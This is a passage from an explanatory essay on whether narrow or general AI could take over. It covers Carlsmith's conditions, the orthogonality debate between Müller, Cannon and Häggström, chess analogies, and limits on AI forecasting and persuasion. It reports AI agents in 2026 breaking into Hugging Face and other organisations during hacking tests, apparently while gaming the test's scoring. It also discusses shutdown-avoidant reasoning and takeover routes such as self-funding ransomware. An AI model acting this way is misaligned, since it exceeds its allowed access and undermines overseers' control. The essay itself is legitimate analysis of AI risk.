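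None of Carlsmith's three conditions mentions general intelligence. The first requires superiority only at "some set of tasks", so a system that was superb at persuasion but mediocre at everything else might meet it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* also allows the system to consist of many smaller ones working together. The third condition, strategic awareness, is harder for a narrow system to meet. To predict what would happen if it took over a country's power grid, a machine would need extensive knowledge of technology, politics and human behaviour, which AlphaZero could never acquire by playing more chess. A machine that could plan with all that knowledge would be general in most senses of the word.

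A machine with all three properties would not necessarily be dangerous. Carlsmith's argument also depends on some of these machines seeking power for goals that conflict with people's, and gaining so much of it that they permanently disempower humanity (*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, 2023).

People could also supply whatever properties a machine lacks. Officers planning a coup might use a narrow program to identify colleagues loyal to the government, and do all the strategic thinking themselves. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that narrow AI could help a nuclear superpower's secret service exploit its existing advantages, perhaps enough to dominate the world. Both plans would still require general intelligence, but it would come from the people taking power, who would use the machine as a tool.

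### Whether the machine must maintain itself

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, argues that a machine could act against its program only if it became alive. Writing for the Internet Governance Project, he says that only living things can have preferences, so a machine has no values or purposes of its own, however intelligent it becomes. To be alive in his sense, it would have to be able to reproduce and to preserve itself whatever people wanted. Today's computers depend on people for energy and materials, and people can switch them off.

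Mueller points out that viruses, cockroaches and rats compete with people very successfully without being superintelligent. If he is right, general intelligence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a machine to threaten humanity. He thinks governments worried about a competing form of life should pay attention to biotechnology laboratories, not software developers.

To outlast humanity, a machine would need to run power stations and replace its own parts, and no machine can do this at present. It would not need these abilities while people were still doing the work, just as a dictator does not have to grow his own food. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine a future form of ransomware (software that blocks access to computers until the owners pay) that spends its income on hiring people to spread and improve it. These people would maintain the program for the money. The off switch has limits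 too, because somebody has to notice the problem and know what to switch off, which took Knight Capital's staff 45 minutes.

Mueller's claim about values may be strictly correct, but it gives little assurance of safety. The CoinRun agents had no values in his sense, yet they pursued a result their designers had not intended. Mueller does consider autonomous weapons a problem, and he holds the people who build and deploy them responsible. That view of responsibility fits catastrophes that people would cause through narrow systems.

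### Two meanings of intelligence

The usual argument that a machine could take over begins with a superintelligence. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, claim that it uses "intelligence" in two different senses. They reconstruct it as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
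3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Nick Bostrom calls the second premise the orthogonality thesis. AlphaZero illustrates it on a small scale. If DeepMind had scored losses as +1 and wins as −1, the same training method should have produced a program extremely good at losing.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, in which case the conclusion does not follow. In the first premise it means general intelligence, the ability to do everything people can do, but better. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal.

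They then try one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second premise looks false. People can think about their goals and revise them, so a machine that greatly surpasses people in virtually every domain should be able to as well. If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first looks doubtful. AlphaGo has a lot of instrumental intelligence but threatens nobody, because it deals only with the board.

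Müller and Cannon call such a restricted setting a frame. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out orders, with a general, who has to keep reconsidering what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. A Go program would have to change frames as the general does before it could endanger humanity. Müller and Cannon argue that a machine that can do this should also be able to question its goal.

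Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved program called AlphaGo+++. People who fear such a machine suppose that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon consider this distinction arbitrary.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He accepts that a superintelligent machine could think about its goal. But unlike Totschnig, he thinks the machine would judge any alternative goal by its present one, and so would nearly always keep its present one.

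Häggström describes an exception to the orthogonality thesis in which a machine wants as many paper clips as possible. A stronger machine threatens to destroy all the paper clips unless the weaker one adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offers it 10¹⁷ paper clips if it agrees. The weaker machine agrees because this leads to more paper clips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which Häggström wrote with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy, discusses other exceptions. It concludes that they refute only a strong version of the thesis, which says that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any goal in every environment. They don't refute a weaker version, which says that each combination is possible in some environment.

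Häggström also denies that the line between AlphaGo+++'s possible thoughts is arbitrary. The program could consider whether killing everyone is bad, but greater intelligence should make it better at rejecting false claims, such as the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", killing everyone is bad only if it reduces the number of wins.

That reply assumes the machine has no other standard of good and bad. Häggström acknowledges that there might be objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent being would discover and act on. If so, a superintelligent machine would abandon its harmful goal, unless morality favoured human extinction. He doubts that such truths exist. But he concedes that his defence is partly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, which is part of what he is defending.

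Häggström is right that the general and instrumental senses of intelligence are compatible. "General" describes how many things a system can do, and "instrumental" describes what it uses its abilities for. Müller and Cannon cite Legg and Hutter's definition as an example of the instrumental sense, but that definition is also general because it requires success in a wide range of environments. A machine could look outside the game of Go for new ways to win without ever doubting that winning mattered. Müller and Cannon have good reason to expect a general intelligence to be able to question its goals, but they give much less reason to expect that it would reach an answer people would like.

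*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from values too sharply. It argues that evolved intelligence is full of values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. But AlphaZero did not evolve, and what it learned depended on a reward that its designers could have reversed.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues more convincingly that people defend the modest claim that any level of intelligence can in theory be combined with any goal, then rely on a stronger claim about which combinations are likely. We can't infer how likely an intelligent machine is to have a hostile goal from the fact that it could have one.

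Most of this dispute concerns machines far more general than AlphaGo. But Müller and Cannon warn that even without superintelligence, highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant and perhaps catastrophic damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Winning despite weaknesses

*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* argues that an AI system might defeat humanity while remaining worse than people at some tasks. It draws an analogy to Stockfish, which beats every human player even though it misjudges some locked positions, a weakness that a beginner can see.

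This is a good reason to take the danger seriously before there is a machine without weaknesses. But the post's example is a machine that dominates people at everything except one set of abstract puzzles. Such a machine would be very general, so the analogy does not show that a narrow one could take over.

The analogy also assumes that a struggle for control would be like chess, with fixed rules and equal starting forces. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that AlphaZero is superhuman only when the sides are equal. It estimates AlphaZero's rating at 3500 and a grandmaster's at 2500, and values a pawn at about 200 rating points. On these figures, playing without a queen would lower AlphaZero's rating by about 2000 points, to 1500. Under the Elo formula, the grandmaster's expected score would then be more than 99%.

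These figures are estimates, not match results. A queen is usually worth nine pawns, which would leave AlphaZero at 1700, but 200 points per pawn may not hold for such a large disadvantage. A program might also do better if it had practised without a queen. According to the post about Stockfish, the engine Komodo beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura in 2020 despite starting two pawns down. Greater skill can therefore make up for some disadvantages, but no engine can win with only a king.

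In a conflict with machines, people would start with a much larger advantage than an extra queen in chess, because they control the power stations, factories and off switches. They could gradually lose that advantage by giving machines control of these things for convenience or profit. The lack of fixed rules could help either side. People might lead a machine into situations it handles badly, as Kellin Pelrine did with KataGo, and a machine might do something nobody had prepared for.

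A superintelligence would still face physical limits. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that it would need energy and equipment, as people do, and could not design a working fusion power plant without experiments. AlphaZero avoided the delays of physical experiments because it could test strategies in millions of simulated board games.

### How much room people leave for improvement

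How far a machine can surpass people depends on the task. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a careful child, but chess is hard enough that an engine can beat the world champion in every match.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that few real tasks leave as much room as chess to improve on human performance. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They expect trained people to be close to the best possible performance in these tasks, because some error is unavoidable.

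A simple calculation shows what they mean by unavoidable error. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event really has a 70% chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says 70% and gets an average score of:

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

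Someone who says 60% gets an average score of 0.22, so even perfect knowledge of the odds would improve the score only slightly. But the example assumes that the human forecaster is already nearly right. Experiments are needed to measure how close people are to the limit.

In several experiments, language models have changed people's opinions at least as effectively as human persuaders did. This suggests that people are not as close to the limit of persuasion as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. It does not directly refute their prediction, which was about getting people to act against their own interests.

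The evidence on forecasting is more favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best human forecasters were still more accurate than the best language models, but it projected from past trends that the models would catch up around the end of 2026. Even if they do, they will still be far from having the lead over the best people that chess engines have.

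Carlsmith includes persuasion among the tasks that give significant power, so these results suggest that AI systems are closer to meeting his first condition. However, the results are not evidence about narrow systems, because language models can do many things besides persuade.

### The break-ins of 2026

The AI agents that broke into real companies' systems in 2026 were also general-purpose. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Also in July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

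These incidents make it less necessary to argue from narrow systems, although they do not support the claim that narrow systems are dangerous. When Deep Blue and AlphaGo won their matches, narrow programs were the best examples of capable machines acting alone. General-purpose agents now provide direct evidence that such machines can do harm. It is also less reassuring that chess programs can only play chess, because a general-purpose agent can enter a company's network.

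The break-ins are weaker evidence about a lasting takeover. METR thought the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. That goal led them to attack a real company, but it is very different from seeking permanent power over people.
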